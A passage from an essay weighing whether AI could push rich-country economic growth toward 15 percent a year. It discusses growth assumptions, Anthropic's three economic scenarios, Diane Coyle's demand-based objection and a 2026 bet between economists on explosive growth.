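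The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy a lot of economic value. Stopping an economy for one day costs about 0.27 percent of a year's output, so the direct losses from attacks would have to be enormous to cut growth from 15 percent to 5 percent. Attacks could do more harm indirectly, by slowing AI adoption. A bank that lost its records in an AI-driven attack might wait years before giving AI access to its accounts again.

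The fifth is that technology advances explosively because AI automates research. This may not be necessary, at least for a few years of very fast growth, since Erdil and Besiroglu calculated explosive growth without it.

The list of five assumptions is a good guide to what could go wrong, but each assumption is more likely to hold if the others do. AI good enough to automate most of the economy quickly would probably also automate much of research, and large profits would encourage investment. Multiplying the individual probabilities would therefore make rapid growth look less likely than it is. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of holding, for example, multiplying would give only a 17 percent chance that all five hold.

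### Anthropic's scenarios and Coyle's objection

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models what AI could do to the American economy by 2030. The table combines its results with task shares and unemployment figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and growth rates from the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026).

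| Scenario | Tasks AI is used for | Output compared with no AI | Growth a year | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% | 0.1 points higher than without AI |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | 15.4% | nearly 12% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares AI's effect in the modest scenario to that of the internet, which is hard to see in national statistics. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), AI in the substantial scenario can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, though firms don't yet use it for all the work it can do. In the extreme scenario, it outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work.

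Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and when they entered the respondents' median expectations about AI into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario. Growth in that scenario is 5.4 percent, only slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline.

In the extreme scenario, the economy could follow a very different path from Britain's. Almost all of the gain comes after 2027, so growth would be nearly 10 percentage points higher than without AI for about three years. Wages for office and professional work end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations end up 34 percent higher. Handloom weavers also earned more for a time after spinning became cheap, and electricians could be in a similar position until robots can do their work.

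Research contributes little to this growth. New ideas raise labor productivity by well under 1 percent in every scenario, partly because physical tasks hold research back. Anthropic's description of the extreme scenario mentions AI that improves itself, but the model represents this as an assumption about how quickly AI takes over tasks. The model therefore reaches 15.4 percent growth without fully meeting Moll and Imas's fifth condition.

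The model probably errs in both directions. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, which could make growth faster. It also leaves out the possibility that displaced workers spend less, which would reduce demand and slow growth. Because of this second omission, its extreme scenario can't test the third condition.

In the Bennett School article, the economist Diane Coyle objects that most economic studies of AI neglect demand, focusing on how much more people could produce and rarely on what the extra output would be for. In her view, growth comes from meeting needs that people still have, so a problem stops driving growth once a technology has solved it. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, but by the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second.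 Generating electricity now accounts for only about 2 percent of British output, and printing for 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way as it becomes cheap, while people spend more on human relationships, trust and handmade things.

Coyle's examples are good evidence that an indispensable technology can be a small part of the economy. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a light bulb can only provide light, and once people had enough of it, they spent their money on things from other industries. AI might be able to provide many of the things people want next, from medical advice to film. Her argument is strongest if people turn to services that need another person's time. A therapist cannot see ten times as many clients a week, so an economy that spent most of its income on such services could not grow 15 percent a year for long.

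Coyle also compares the extreme scenario to China's growth over a quarter of a century. Growth in the scenario would be faster than China's, which averaged about 10 percent a year during its boom, and China had richer countries to learn from.

Moll and Imas acknowledge that national income statistics may also leave out some of AI's benefits. If a free AI tutor replaces a $50 lesson, measured output falls even if the student learns just as much. People could therefore become better off faster than measured output grows.

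### A bet on 15 percent

In August 2026 Moll and four others bet on the disagreement. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. They stake $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not win the bet, and only humans count as population.

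Odds of four to one imply a 20 percent chance, at which neither side expects to gain. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll that it is lower, but five people's stakes are little evidence of what economists in general believe. The threshold is so high that even Anthropic's extreme scenario would fall just short if the population grew half a percent a year, because growth of 15.4 percent in total output would then be about 14.8 percent per person.

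Growth in the rich countries is still ordinary. Wren-Lewis (2026), in *Signs of recovery in comparative UK economic growth*, finds that the United States has grown fastest among seven large rich economies since 2024, largely because of the AI boom. Canada and Britain came next, with output in the second quarter of 2026 only about 2.5 percent above its 2024 average. American productivity is rising at its fastest pace in decades, but Federal Reserve research attributes much of the recent improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labor (International Business Times, *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades*, 2026). Some of that investment is in AI, so construction for AI may be raising growth before use of the technology does.

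To rise from 2 percent to 15 percent in seven years, the growth rate would have to double about every two and a half years. That is far faster than Britain's acceleration, but growth theory doesn't rule it out, and AI capabilities have recently improved at least as fast.

There is fairly strong evidence that a rich economy's capital markets, power grids and large amount of office work would help growth speed up sooner than it did in Britain. Its higher starting growth rate, large service sector, laws and limits on demand make it likely that growth would rise by a smaller multiple. These limits are moderately good evidence against double-digit growth in the next decade, but weak evidence about growth after that.
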